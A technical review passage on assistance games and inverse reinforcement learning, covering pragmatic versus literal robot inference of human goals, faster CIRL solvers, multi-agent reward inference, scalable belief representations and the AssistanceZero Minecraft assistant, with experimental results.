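A larger α means a more deliberate teacher. In the grass example, a literal observer gives "allowed" a probability of 1 after the grass path and 1/3 after the pavement. At α = 1, a person allowed on the grass takes the pavement with probability 1/4, and a pragmatic observer who sees the pavement gives "allowed" a probability of 1/5. At α = 3, the pragmatic observer's probability falls to 0.03. This teacher considers only the learner's belief, whereas the teaching human in the block example also considers the reward from the task. The model therefore predicts detours and even loops when the penalty for extra steps is small.

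In the first experiment, 59 online participants moved through a grid to one of three possible goals. Those in the "do" group earned a bonus for reaching the goal. Those in the "show" group earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, the "show" group arrived from the direction that best ruled out the other goals an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the "do" group (p < .001). For the third goal, the "show" group changed direction more often than the "do" group, which the model had not predicted.

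In the second experiment, each of three tile colours was either safe or lost the player 2 points, which gives eight possible reward functions. The 58 participants knew which colours were safe, and those in the "show" group also earned the points of a learner who would apply what they had learned in another grid. The "show" group visited a wider variety of safe colours than the "do" group and returned to earlier tiles more often (1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10). Despite these detours, they earned about as many points from their own moves as the "do" group (p = 0.80).

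The showing model fit the "show" group better, and the standard model fit the "do" group better. The first result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the showing model had four adjustable parameters and the standard model had one. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumed that everyone was just doing the task, recovered the true rewards better from the "show" group than from the "do" group, so a helper can benefit from a partner's teaching without modelling it.

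### A faster way to solve assistance games

If the two conditions of the one-round theorem do not hold, the players have to plan over several steps. An earlier method turned the game into a POMDP in which the planner chooses the robot's action and a rule for what the human would do under each θ. With |A_H| human actions, |A_R| robot actions and |Θ| reward hypotheses, the planner has |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| options at every step. Three actions for each player and six hypotheses already give 2,187 options.

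Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid listing these rules. A robot plan σ specifies the robot's action now, a_R, and a further plan σ(a_H) for each action the human might take. The human knows θ, so once σ is fixed, the planner can compute directly how good each action is for the human. If s includes θ, and V_σ(s) is the value of following plan σ from s, then

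Q_H(s, a_H, σ) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) V_σ(a_H)(s′)

V_σ(s) = R(s) + γ Σ_{a_H} π_H(a_H | s, σ) Q_H(s, a_H, σ)

where π_H is proportional to exp(β Q_H). For a perfectly rational human, the sum over actions becomes a maximum. The planner now chooses among |A_R| actions, which reduces the time and memory for each step by a factor of about |A_H|^|Θ|. The update also gives the right policy for a noisy human, which the earlier method could not do.

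Malik and colleagues tested this on a cooking game in which the robot does not know the recipe. With two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11. With four or more recipes, the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.31 seconds with six. Adding ingredients was harder than adding recipes, because each ingredient gives both players more actions. With three ingredients, the new method took five seconds and the old one had not finished after two hours.

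The solutions contain signals that nobody programmed. In one game, the human wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or a soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the robot starts with the meat. The human then prepares tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich. Waiting would waste a turn for someone working alone, but here the robot can infer from it that the human doesn't want soup. In the simulations, pairs that used these solutions always made the right dish, whereas a task-only human and a literal robot failed up to half the time.

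A further simulation with four recipes separated what the human did from what the robot expected. The numbers are the share of games in which the pair made the right dish:

| Human's actual behaviour | Robot expects a rational teacher | Robot expects a noisy teacher | Robot expects a rational task-only human | Robot expects a noisy task-only human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rational teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
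| noisy teacher | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| rational, task-only | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| noisy, task-only | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The human's behaviour mattered much more than the robot's model of the human. When the human taught, a robot that modelled the human as rational and pursuing only the task did as well as one that modelled the human as a teacher. When the human was noisy and did not teach, both robots that modelled the human as a teacher did worse than the robot with the correct model.

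In a small pilot, 12 people cooked with a virtual robot of each kind. The pragmatic robot succeeded only marginally more often overall (p = 0.08), but did significantly better in the hardest version, which had five recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. The experimenters had told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer", so the labels may have influenced the ratings. Many participants also said they behaved much the same way with both robots.

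### The cost of assuming a teacher

A robot usually doesn't know whether its partner is teaching. Milli and Dragan ask which mistake is worse, reading a teaching human literally or reading a task-only human pragmatically. They prove that the second is never better than the first. Let U be the payoff the players share, which can be the task reward or the accuracy of the robot's inference. Then

U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(task-only, literal) ≥ U(task-only, pragmatic)

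with the human first in each pair. The pragmatic robot is the best response to a teaching human, which gives the first inequality. A teaching human does at least as well with a literal robot as a task-only human does, which gives the second. The literal robot is the best response to a task-only human, which gives the third.

The block example shows the size of the effect. Suppose people want the squat shape 20% of the time, the robot knows this, and everyone is highly rational. The pairs then build the right shape this often:

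| Human | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| teaching | 80% | 100% |
| task-only | 80% | 60% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape. Half of the task-only people who want the tall shape happen to place their block at the side, and the pragmatic robot fails with them.

Which robot to build depends on how many people teach, so the ranking alone is not enough to decide. In the block example, the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than half of people teach. For any b below 1/3, the share who teach must exceed (1 − 3b)/(1 − b), which rises to 98% when b is 0.01. If b is above 1/3, the two robots respond to the human in the same way.

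Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' second experiment. Each robot guessed which of the eight reward functions the person had been given. As the ranking predicts, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot was with people who were teaching. But the pragmatic robot was also slightly, though not significantly, less accurate than the literal one with people who were teaching, even though it was more accurate with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

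One possible explanation is that some people in the teaching group did not really teach. The task-only model was the better fit for 89.7% of people in the "do" group, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the "show" group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mix of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which was still higher than the literal robot's. The mix explains only part of the result, so real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways. Giving the pragmatic robot a combination of the two models did not improve its accuracy, even though the combination predicted people's actions much better.

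A model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inference, as an example from the paper shows. There are two hypotheses with equal priors, three possible observations and nine data points:

| Hypothesis and observation | Times observed | Probability in model 1 | Probability in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁, x₁ | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| θ₁, x₂ | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| θ₂, x₂ | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| θ₂, x₃ | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

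Model 1 makes the nine observations four times as probable as model 2 does, mainly because it expects x₃ more often under θ₂. But x₃ identifies θ₂ with certainty in both models, so a more accurate probability for it does not help the observer. Only x₂ is ambiguous. Model 1 gives each hypothesis a probability of 1/2 after x₂, while model 2 gives θ₂ a probability of 2/3 and is right two times out of three. The product of the probabilities assigned to the true hypotheses is 1/8 for model 1 and 4/27 for model 2, so model 2 is better for inference. (The paper prints 8/81 for model 2, which would reverse the conclusion, but its own data give 4/27.)

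### Does control over the robot answer the objection?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond that a pragmatic robot is more responsive to the human's actions whether or not its model of the human is accurate, and so gives the human more control. This is true in the block example, where a person who wants the squat shape cannot get it from a literal robot when b = 0.2. With a pragmatic robot, the person can get either shape by choosing the right move, and can learn which move that is from one or two failures.

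The robot's prior may also be wrong. Suppose the robot still starts from 0.2, but people want the squat shape half the time. The literal robot succeeds 50% of the time, while the pragmatic robot succeeds 75%, even if nobody teaches. In this example, the pragmatic robot does better with task-only people whenever more than a third of them want the squat shape.

But Milli and Dragan's objection concerns how well a robot does with people as they actually behave, and the possibility of control does not help someone who doesn't know the convention. If the prior is accurate and people do not teach, the pragmatic robot succeeds 60% of the time and the literal robot 80%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also suggest that the pragmatic approach reduces overconfidence. In this example it increases it, because when someone who acts only to complete the task wants the tall shape and places a block at the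 side, the pragmatic robot becomes almost certain that they want the squat one.

The reply is therefore a good argument for pragmatic robots when people will use the same robot repeatedly and can see how it responds, or when the robot's prior is unreliable. It is weaker for a robot that meets each person once. That robot could keep a probability q that the person is teaching and use

P(a | s, b, θ) = q P₂(a | s, b, θ) + (1 − q) P₀(a | s, θ)

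With b = 0.2 and highly rational people, its belief in the squat shape after "side" is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4(1 − q)), or 0.625 when q is 0.7. It would act on the signal only when q is above 1/2, which is also when the pragmatic robot does better on average. Milli and Dragan's results suggest that this approach may not help with real demonstrations.

### Partners who respond to each other without signalling

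People can also influence each other's choices without trying to inform anyone. Suppose two people can each go for item A or item B. Someone who likes A gains 2 by reaching it alone, but loses 1 if both people go for it. B is worth 1 to everyone, whatever the other person does. If one of them takes B, they may dislike A or want to avoid a collision.

A common model for such cases is a softmax equilibrium, also called a quantal response equilibrium, in which each person's policy is a softmax response to the policies of the others:

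π_i(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q̄_i(s, a))

Q̄_i is person i's expected return, averaged over what the others will do. If both people like A and each goes for it with probability p, then A is worth 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p to each of them. At β = 1, the equilibrium must satisfy

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1 − 3p)))

which gives p = 0.429, so each takes B with probability 0.571. An observer who ignored the other person would compare 2 with 1 and expect B only 26.9% of the time. If neither person likes A and going for it always costs 1, the probability of B is 0.881. Seeing someone take B is therefore evidence of 1.5 to 1 that they don't like A, and the observer who ignores the other person overstates it as 3.3 to 1.

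Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use this equilibrium as a likelihood for groups of agents who may care about each other. In a group of n agents, agent i has a reward r_i of its own and an altruism level λ_i, and acts on

R_i = r_i + (λ_i / (n − 1)) Σ_{k≠i} r_k

An agent with λ_i = 0 ignores the others' rewards, one with λ_i = 1 gives their average reward as much weight as its own, and one with a negative λ_i prefers their average reward to be lower.

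Observing one group is not generally enough to separate r_i from λ_i. A cook who passes a colleague an onion may like passing onions or may want to help the colleague. Watching the same cook with someone who has no use for an onion helps to show which. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if each agent appears in two groups, and its actions lead to sufficiently different outcomes in the two, the agents' policies determine every λ_i exactly and every r_i up to a constant. The proof assumes that the observer knows the policies and β, and that the agents know each other's rewards.

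They also treat the equilibrium as unique for given rewards, which is not true in general. If two people each gain 1 for choosing the same door and nothing otherwise, there are three equilibria at β = 4, in which each person chooses the left door 98%, 50% or 2% of the time. An observer who uses an equilibrium likelihood in such a game also needs to know which equilibrium the people have settled on.

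Computing equilibria for every candidate reward is slow, so Villin and Dimitrakakis propose a second method that avoids it. This method first infers a range of plausible policies from the data, then favours rewards under which each agent's policy is close to a softmax response to the others'. They tested both methods on random three-player games with 200 trajectories, scaling the error in λ so that random guessing scores 1:

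| Method | Four different groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| equilibrium likelihood | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| policies first, then rewards | 0.024 | 0.352 |

The faster method needed several groups to work well, while the equilibrium likelihood did nearly as well with one group. The simulated agents played softmax equilibria, which favours the equilibrium likelihood. The tests do not show whether people's behaviour is close to a softmax equilibrium.

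People who have just met do not know each other's rewards, so *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) assumes that each teammate keeps a belief about the others and adapts as the task goes on. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others want or believe. The observer starts with a list of possible reward profiles, such as "cares only about the task" or "cares only about helping". It uses Bayes' rule to reconstruct how one teammate's belief about another would have changed after each action. It then infers each teammate's reward separately with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, simulating the others according to the reconstructed beliefs. In this model, a person's choices depend on what they believed about their teammates at the time, which may have been wrong.

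The test was a simulated rescue task in which a medic and an explorer had to evacuate victims together. Both agents knew each other's true rewards, but the observer did not know this. When the observer assumed that each agent always believed its teammate's goals were the opposite of the real ones, the inferred reward weights never settled. When the opposite goals were just one of three possible profiles, their probability fell to near zero and the method worked. It also reproduced the agents' behaviour fairly well when the only profiles were random, task-focused and helping, none of which was correct. In a second test, the simulated agents had to learn about each other, and the method again produced similar behaviour.

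The inferred rewards were less accurate than the behaviour. The medic's true weights were 0.63 for evacuating victims and 0.03 for waiting, but the weights inferred with the three incorrect profiles were 0.28 and 0.26. The medic often had to wait for the explorer before it could evacuate anyone, and the method attributed much of that waiting to a preference for it.

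## Representing beliefs when reward components multiply

The two-item example needed only a few hypotheses. A household robot may have to learn how its partner values dozens of things, and the number of possible combinations of values grows very quickly with each added item.

### Counting the hypotheses

The count depends on what a hypothesis specifies about the K reward components:

- If each component is either wanted or not, there are 2^K hypotheses.
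- If each component has one of m levels of value, there are m^K.
- If a hypothesis is a strict ranking of the components, there are K!.
- If a hypothesis is a list of weights in steps of 1/n that sum to one, there are C(n + K − 1, K − 1).

The last formula counts the ways to divide n equal shares among K components. For example, with two components and steps of 0.1, the first weight can be 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1. This gives 11 hypotheses, which matches C(11, 1) = 11.

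The table gives the counts for K = 10, assuming 8 bytes of memory per probability and one second to solve the planning problem for each hypothesis.

| Hypotheses | Number | Memory | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| wanted or not | 1,024 | 8 kB | 17 minutes |
| five levels each | 9,765,625 | 78 MB | 113 days |
| strict rankings | 3,628,800 | 29 MB | 42 days |
| weights in tenths | 92,378 | 0.7 MB | 26 hours |

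A ranking doesn't determine any returns, so an observer who uses rankings also has to assume how much each rank is worth.

The first obstacle is usually computing the likelihoods rather than storing the belief. A laptop can hold ten million probabilities and multiply each by a likelihood, but a softmax over Q\* needs the optimal values under every hypothesis, and so does planning with QMDP. At K = 20, five levels per component give about 95 trillion hypotheses, which is also too many to store.

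Two shortcuts reduce the planning. Both need an additive reward, such as the weighted sum of features that Ziebart and colleagues used. Bogert and Doshi (2021), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments*, describe this as the common form. If φ_k(τ) is the total amount of feature k along a trajectory and θ_k is its weight, then

R(τ; θ) = Σ_k θ_k φ_k(τ)

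The observer can compute each route's features once and then get the route's return under any hypothesis with K multiplications. This helps only if the observer can list the routes, and their number also grows quickly. With ten items to fetch, there are 1,024 possible sets of items, and 9,864,101 routes if the order matters.

The other shortcut applies when a helper must choose one plan and will learn nothing more. The expected return of a plan with trajectory τ is Σ_k E[θ_k] φ_k(τ), which depends on the helper's beliefs only through the mean of each component θ_k. The helper can therefore solve a single planning problem using those means, however many hypotheses it has. If it can learn while acting, the means are not enough, because the best action may depend on what it has observed.

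The same growth can occur in algorithms with polynomial running-time guarantees. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a human and an assistant who play an assistance game repeatedly. Given enough rounds, their algorithms earn nearly 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best pair of policies' total reward, or more. The running time is polynomial in the number of states and actions, but if the hidden state records which of K items the human wants, there are 2^K such states, so the time can still grow exponentially with K.

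### When the belief splits into separate parts

Under some conditions the observer can keep one probability for each item instead of one for each combination. Let x_k be 1 if the partner fetches item k and 0 if not. Let θ_k be the item's value to the partner and c_k the effort of fetching it. The return is

R(x; θ) = Σ_k x_k (θ_k − c_k)

If the partner can choose any combination of items, the normaliser sums over every list of zeros and ones, and the sum becomes a product:

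Z(θ) = Σ_x ∏_k exp(β x_k (θ_k − c_k)) = ∏_k [1 + exp(β(θ_k − c_k))]

The softmax probability is then a product as well, with one factor per item:

P(x | θ) = ∏_k exp(β x_k (θ_k − c_k)) / [1 + exp(β(θ_k − c_k))]

If the priors are independent, the joint prior is also a product, ∏_k P(θ_k), so by Bayes' rule each item's posterior depends only on its own prior and on whether the partner fetched it. This also requires that the return, including effort, be a sum over items and that the partner be free to choose any combination of them. With ten items at five levels each, the observer stores 50 numbers instead of 9,765,625.

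The two-item example did not meet these conditions, because it had no hypothesis "wants nothing" and no option "fetch nothing". Adding both gives four hypotheses, each with a prior of 1/4, and four options. At β = 1, a partner fetches a wanted item with probability e² / (1 + e²) = 0.881 and an unwanted one with probability e⁻¹ / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.269. If the partner fetches only A,

P(A wanted) = 0.881 / (0.881 + 0.269) = 0.766

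P(B wanted) = 0.119 / (0.119 + 0.731) = 0.140

The probability that the partner wants both is the product, 0.107.

Rankings and weights that sum to one can't split this way, because their priors are not independent. If one weight is 0.9, the others must sum to 0.1. An unknown β also links the components, since a partner who seems careless about one item is probably careless about the rest. The belief still splits if β is held fixed, so the observer can keep a separate set of item probabilities for each value of β. With ten items and three possible values of β, that takes 30 item probabilities, plus three for β itself.

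The derivation uses a softmax over complete sets of items. A softmax over single actions usually makes beliefs about the items depend on each other, because a partner who decides which item to fetch first compares them.

### How limited time and routes link the components

Removing "fetch nothing" while keeping all four hypotheses is enough to make the items dependent. A convenient measure is the odds ratio, which is the odds that the partner wants B if they want A, divided by the odds that they want B if they don't want A. It equals 1 when the two are independent. After the partner fetches only A, the beliefs are:

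| What the partner could do | P(A wanted) | P(B wanted) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| any combination | 0.766 | 0.140 | 1 |
| anything except fetching nothing | 0.640 | 0.112 | 1.82 |
| carry one item at most | 0.838 | 0.326 | 2.80 |
| any combination, with no extra effort for a second item | 0.718 | 0.097 | 0.75 |

In the second row, the partner had to fetch something. If they didn't want A, they probably didn't want B either, since otherwise they would have fetched B. In the third row, if the partner wanted A, leaving B behind is little evidence about whether they wanted B, because fetching A used up their only trip. In the last row, a partner who wanted both would have picked up B too at no extra effort, so wanting A makes wanting B less likely.

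The exponentials in the likelihoods cancel from the odds ratio when the value of each item adds to the return separately. With independent priors, this leaves

odds ratio = Z(wants A) × Z(wants B) / [Z(wants both) × Z(wants nothing)]

The same formula therefore holds whichever route the partner takes. The odds ratio equals 1 when Z is a product, but Z is generally not a product when time, carrying capacity or routes are limited. The dependence also grows over repeated trips. After three trips on which the partner had to fetch at least one item, the odds ratio is 1.82 cubed, or about 6.

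A limit on how many items the partner can carry can change what a helper should do. Suppose there are ten items like A and B, each wanted with a prior probability of 1/2, and the partner fetches three. If the partner could have fetched any number, each item left behind has a 0.140 probability of being wanted. Bringing an item is worthwhile only above 0.25, so the helper should bring none of the seven, even though there is a 65% chance that the partner wants at least one of them. If the partner could carry only three, the probability for each rises to 0.344, and the helper should bring all seven.

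Although the belief no longer splits into independent parts, the observer can still find the likelihood of each hypothesis with little computation. The items are alike, so Z depends only on how many of them the partner wants, and there are 11 possible numbers. If the items differ, the observer can compute Z without listing the sets by adding items to the sum one at a time and keeping a separate subtotal for sets of zero, one, two and three items.

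An observer can also ignore the dependence. In the example without "fetch nothing", multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.071 for wanting both, compared with the correct 0.084. The difference is small after one observation but grows with more trips. The observer can compromise by storing joint probabilities only for items that strongly affect each other, such as those in the same room.

### Sampling the reward weights

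If the belief does not split, the observer can represent it with reward functions sampled by Metropolis-Hastings. The share of samples in which B is worth fetching estimates the probability that it is. With N independent samples, the standard error of an estimated probability p is √(p(1 − p)/N), whatever the value of K. With 1,000 such samples, the error is about 0.014 near the helper's threshold.

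Adding reward components also makes the sampler explore more slowly. It proposes each new value near the previous one, so successive samples are similar, and 1,000 of them may be only as informative as a few dozen independent samples. With many weights, a large random step will probably make at least one weight fit much worse, so the sampler has to take small steps. It can also stay near one explanation of the behaviour for a long time and miss another.

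Planning adds to the computation. Bajgar and colleagues note that Ramachandran and Amir's sampler has to solve the partner's planning problem many times, because each proposed reward function has its own Q\*. They had earlier developed a sampler called ValueWalk that mainly proposes optimal Q-values instead. In a discounted MDP, each set of optimal Q-values corresponds to exactly one expected reward function, and finding that function takes one step:

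R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) max_a′ Q\*(s′, a′)

Computing Q-values from rewards requires a planning algorithm. ValueWalk avoids this step, but it is still a Markov chain method and scales poorly to large problems.

### Fitting an approximate posterior

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The observer chooses a family of distributions with a manageable number of parameters, then adjusts those parameters until the distribution is close to the posterior. An update takes much less computation than a long sampling run, but the chosen family limits how accurate the result can be.

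The Q-based method of Bajgar and colleagues (2026) fits a Gaussian distribution to the optimal Q-values. A neural network takes a state and an action and outputs the mean and standard deviation of the Q-value, plus a vector that determines how strongly that Q-value correlates with others. The correlations are necessary because Q-values along a path depend on each other, and because adding the same constant to every action's Q-value in a state leaves the partner's choices unchanged.

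The equation above turns this distribution into one over rewards. The maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, so the method takes the maximum over two actions at a time and replaces each result with a Gaussian of about the same mean and variance. The network is trained to make the observed actions likely, with a penalty for moving the reward distribution away from the prior.

To check the result, Bajgar and colleagues used 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds with a separate unknown reward in each of the 64 cells. Even with only five possible reward levels per cell, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁴ hypotheses. The observer saw five demonstrations of five steps each from a simulated softmax expert with β = 2. The reference was a set of 5,000 samples from ValueWalk. The third method, AVRIL, is an earlier variational method.

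| Measure | ValueWalk | Q-based method | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| true rewards inside the 90% intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| return when planning with the average reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |
| the same plan's average return in the worst 10% of cases | 59.9 | 49.0 | −86.3 |

Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100. The last row uses possible rewards drawn from ValueWalk's samples instead of the true reward.

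AVRIL was badly overconfident, even though the researchers tuned its main setting to match the reference. It keeps a single estimate of the Q-values and ties the rewards to it, which hides much of the uncertainty about the best policy. The Q-based method's intervals contained the true reward about as often as they should have, but its plans did worse than ValueWalk's in the bad cases. That difference matters for a helper meant to avoid rare, serious mistakes.

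The interval test also checks each reward separately, so it does not test whether the method captures the relationships between rewards. A Gaussian has a single peak, so if the behaviour shows that the partner wants either A or B but not both, a Gaussian approximation may put a lot of probability on intermediate rewards that fit neither explanation.

Good uncertainty estimates made the method useful for choosing demonstrations. When the observer could ask for up to 30 demonstrations from starting points it chose, the Q-based method did nearly as well as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten.

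A wide distribution over rewards can mean that the observer is unsure about a fixed value, or that the value itself varies from one occasion to the next. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Bayesian methods usually describe only uncertainty about a fixed reward. Their method learns a distribution of rewards for each state and action by comparing whole distributions of returns instead of averages. For example, if a partner wants tea on half of all mornings, more data would not narrow a correct distribution to a single value for tea. A model with a fixed reward would settle near the average, which does not match how much the partner wants tea on any given morning.

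### Proposing goals before scoring them

Sequential Inverse Plan Search is a particle filter, so it can assign probability only to the hypotheses its particles represent. When there are many hypotheses, it is hard to ensure that the particles include the true one. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, 50 particles drawn from the prior will miss the true one 95% of the time. Including it with 95% probability would take about 3,070 particles, three times the number of hypotheses, so drawing at random from the prior is worse than listing every hypothesis.

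*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses the partner's progress to suggest hypotheses about the goal. The task is the block-spelling game, but the goal can be any English word of three to eight letters that the available blocks can spell. There were 145 to 807 such words, depending on the blocks. Scoring all of them takes time proportional to the number of words, the planning effort per word and the number of actions.

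Their algorithm adds proposals to Sequential Inverse Plan Search. After each action it does the following:

1. Look at what the partner has built so far and propose N words that would complete it. A simple model of letter sequences supplies the words.
2. For each new word, simulate how a partner who wanted it would have planned from the beginning, and calculate how well those plans explain all the actions so far.
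3. Divide each new word's weight by the probability of proposing it.
4. Reweight the older words and resample as before, keeping N particles and merging duplicates.

Step 3 keeps the proposals from counting as evidence. If the letter model proposes "pink" six times as often as "drink", each copy of "pink" gets a sixth of the weight it would otherwise have.

Step 2 removes suggestions that make no sense as plans. When the partner puts I on top of N and K, this suggests "pink". If they then put T on top of P, the letters "ink" still suggest "pink", but a partner who wanted that word would not have covered the P. The planning model makes "pink" unlikely, so resampling drops it.

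The researchers compared this method with two simpler ones, one that scores every possible word and one that uses only the proposals. The times below are per observed action on a laptop. The two methods that plan use the same planner at its most accurate setting.

| Method | Time | Average belief in the true word | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| score every word | 37.95 s | 0.186 | 0 |
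| propose and score, 2 particles | 0.32 s | 0.186 | 0.225 |
| propose and score, 20 particles | 2.14 s | 0.204 | 0.080 |
| propose and score, 50 particles | 4.73 s | 0.203 | 0.055 |
| proposals alone, 50 particles | 0.003 s | 0.146 | 0.035 |

The approximate method did slightly better than the exact calculation. With few particles, it can assign probability only to the words it has proposed. This favours words that complete a visible tower, which probably helped in these scenarios but would not help with partners who build in an unusual order.

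Using more particles barely changed the average accuracy but made the results much steadier. With two particles, the belief in the true word varied between runs by more than its average value, so a helper's actions would often depend on chance. With 20 particles, the belief was reasonably stable, and computing it was still about 18 times as fast as scoring every word.

### Comparison with human guesses

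Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked whether people guess goals this way. They recruited 100 people, who each watched eight of 16 block-stacking scenarios and typed as many guesses as they liked at each pause. Participants could remove guesses later, and the bonus for a correct word was smaller when the list was longer. The researchers excluded 175 of the 800 response sets because the participants had never updated their guesses or never removed any.

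Similarity was the overlap between a model's distribution and the average of people's guesses, divided by the total area the two covered. It was 0.33 to 0.36 for the propose-and-score method, 0.31 for scoring every word, and 0.30 to 0.32 for the proposals alone. The propose-and-score method matched people best with only two particles. Two random halves of the participants had a similarity of 0.44.

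In scenarios where an obvious completion made no sense given the actions, people were clearly more accurate than the proposals alone, which suggests that they consider what a rational partner would have done. The other differences are small, and the researchers chose the model's settings, including the number of particles, to fit these same responses.

A model that reproduces people's inferences can also reproduce their mistakes. In one scenario, the partner was spelling "chump", but the actions at first suggested "jump" and "hump". Most people did not think of "chump" until the last step, and the model with two particles did not propose it until then either. A model that scored every word gave "chump" a substantial probability two steps earlier. A helper that uses proposals should therefore reserve some probability for goals it has not proposed, and be slow to take actions that would be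 harmful if the partner had one of those goals.

The letter model works because English spelling is familiar and predictable. Other tasks need another source of suggestions, possibly foundation models, which are trained on very broad data. According to *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a system called CASPER uses a vision-language model to infer the user's intention from how they have been steering a robot. Once the user confirms the intention, the robot carries out the whole skill. The paper instead treats shared control as a particle filter, and criticises CASPER for committing to a single hypothesis when it could keep several forms of help available.

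Deciding when to act is harder when the helper has to come up with the hypotheses itself. *MindZero* (2026) tests helpers in a gridworld where a simulated person wants to put together two blocks of particular colours. The helper has to generate plausible goals from scratch at every step. If it waits too long, it saves the person little time, and if it acts on a wrong guess, it loses more time when it switches to another goal.

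### AssistanceZero and its goal space

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a task with too many possible goals to list. A person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. Both players can move, place blocks and break them, which gives more than 20,000 possible actions.

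The paper puts the number of possible goals at over 10⁴⁰⁰, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games, but does not derive this number. The whole grid has 1,100 cells, which can be filled in 10¹¹⁰⁰ ways, but every goal must leave a one-block gap on all sides. This limits goals to 9 × 8 × 8 = 576 cells and at most 10⁵⁷⁶ fillings. The figure of 10⁴⁰⁰ is therefore best read as a rough count of possible block arrangements. For example, five plausible block types in each of the 576 cells would give about 10⁴⁰³, though the paper does not describe this calculation.

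The goals the assistant had to infer came from a dataset of houses that people had built, with separate houses for training and testing, so the 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals were not equally likely. Real houses have walls, floors and roofs, and much of the task is learning these regularities. A list of hypotheses would be useless with so many possible goals, but their number is a poor measure of how hard the goals are to guess.

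The reward is additive. Let d(s, θ) be the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current state s into the goal θ. Then

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

where s′ is the state after both players have acted. (The paper prints the two terms the other way round, which would reward mistakes.) A useful block earns 1. Each action changes a single cell, so the distance is a sum over cells.

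### Predicting cells and searching ahead

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero can look ahead because it knows the rules of the game. An assistant doesn't know what the person will do next or which actions will earn reward, so the network has to predict both. It takes the history of the game as input and has four outputs:

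- a probability for each assistant action
- an estimate of the total future reward
- a probability for each action the person might take next
- a probability for each block type in each cell of the goal

The network's last output is the belief, which consists of 11,000 numbers, ten for each cell. The network learns to produce them by playing with a simulated person. After each game, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that its predictions gave to the true goal. On average, this penalty is lowest when the network predicts the correct posterior probability for each cell. The simulated person's behaviour therefore supplies the observation model, and the observer never calculates a likelihood or a normaliser.

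To choose an action, the program simulates possible continuations. At each point h in a simulation it picks the assistant action a with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c π(a | h) √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations that took the action, π is the network's probability for it, and N counts earlier visits. The second term favours actions that have high probability under the network but that the search has rarely tried. The program then draws a human action from the network's prediction, adds both actions to the history and runs the network again to get new predictions.

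The expected reward in a simulation is an average over goals, Σ_θ p(θ | h) R(s, a; θ). This sum has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ terms, but each action affects one cell and rewards add across cells, so the program can compute the average from just the ten probabilities for that cell.

### What separate cell predictions leave out

Suppose an assistant knows that a wall of 20 cells will be either all brick or all wood, with equal probability. Predicting each cell separately gives brick and wood a probability of 1/2 each in every cell. If the cells were independent, nearly all the probability would go to walls that mix the two materials, and an all-brick wall would have a probability of less than one in a million.

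This doesn't affect the expected reward of placing one block, which depends on one cell. It would affect learning if the assistant updated each cell separately, because seeing the person place a brick in one cell would change the belief about only that cell. AssistanceZero avoids the problem by predicting all the cells again from the whole history. After one brick, the network can raise the probability of brick in all 20 cells if it has learned from other houses that walls are usually uniform.

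The numbers at any one moment still do not show how the cells are related, so the assistant cannot use them to sample a complete, plausible house. It also cannot tell whether it faces one question about the whole wall or 20 unrelated ones, which would matter if it could ask the person. The shortcut for the expected reward fails if the reward depends on combinations, for instance if the person cares more about symmetry than about any particular block.

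### Results with simulated people

The main baseline was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that learns a policy by trial and error without predicting the goal or searching ahead. Each assistant played with the same simulated person, an imitation of human players, on 1,000 houses from the test set.

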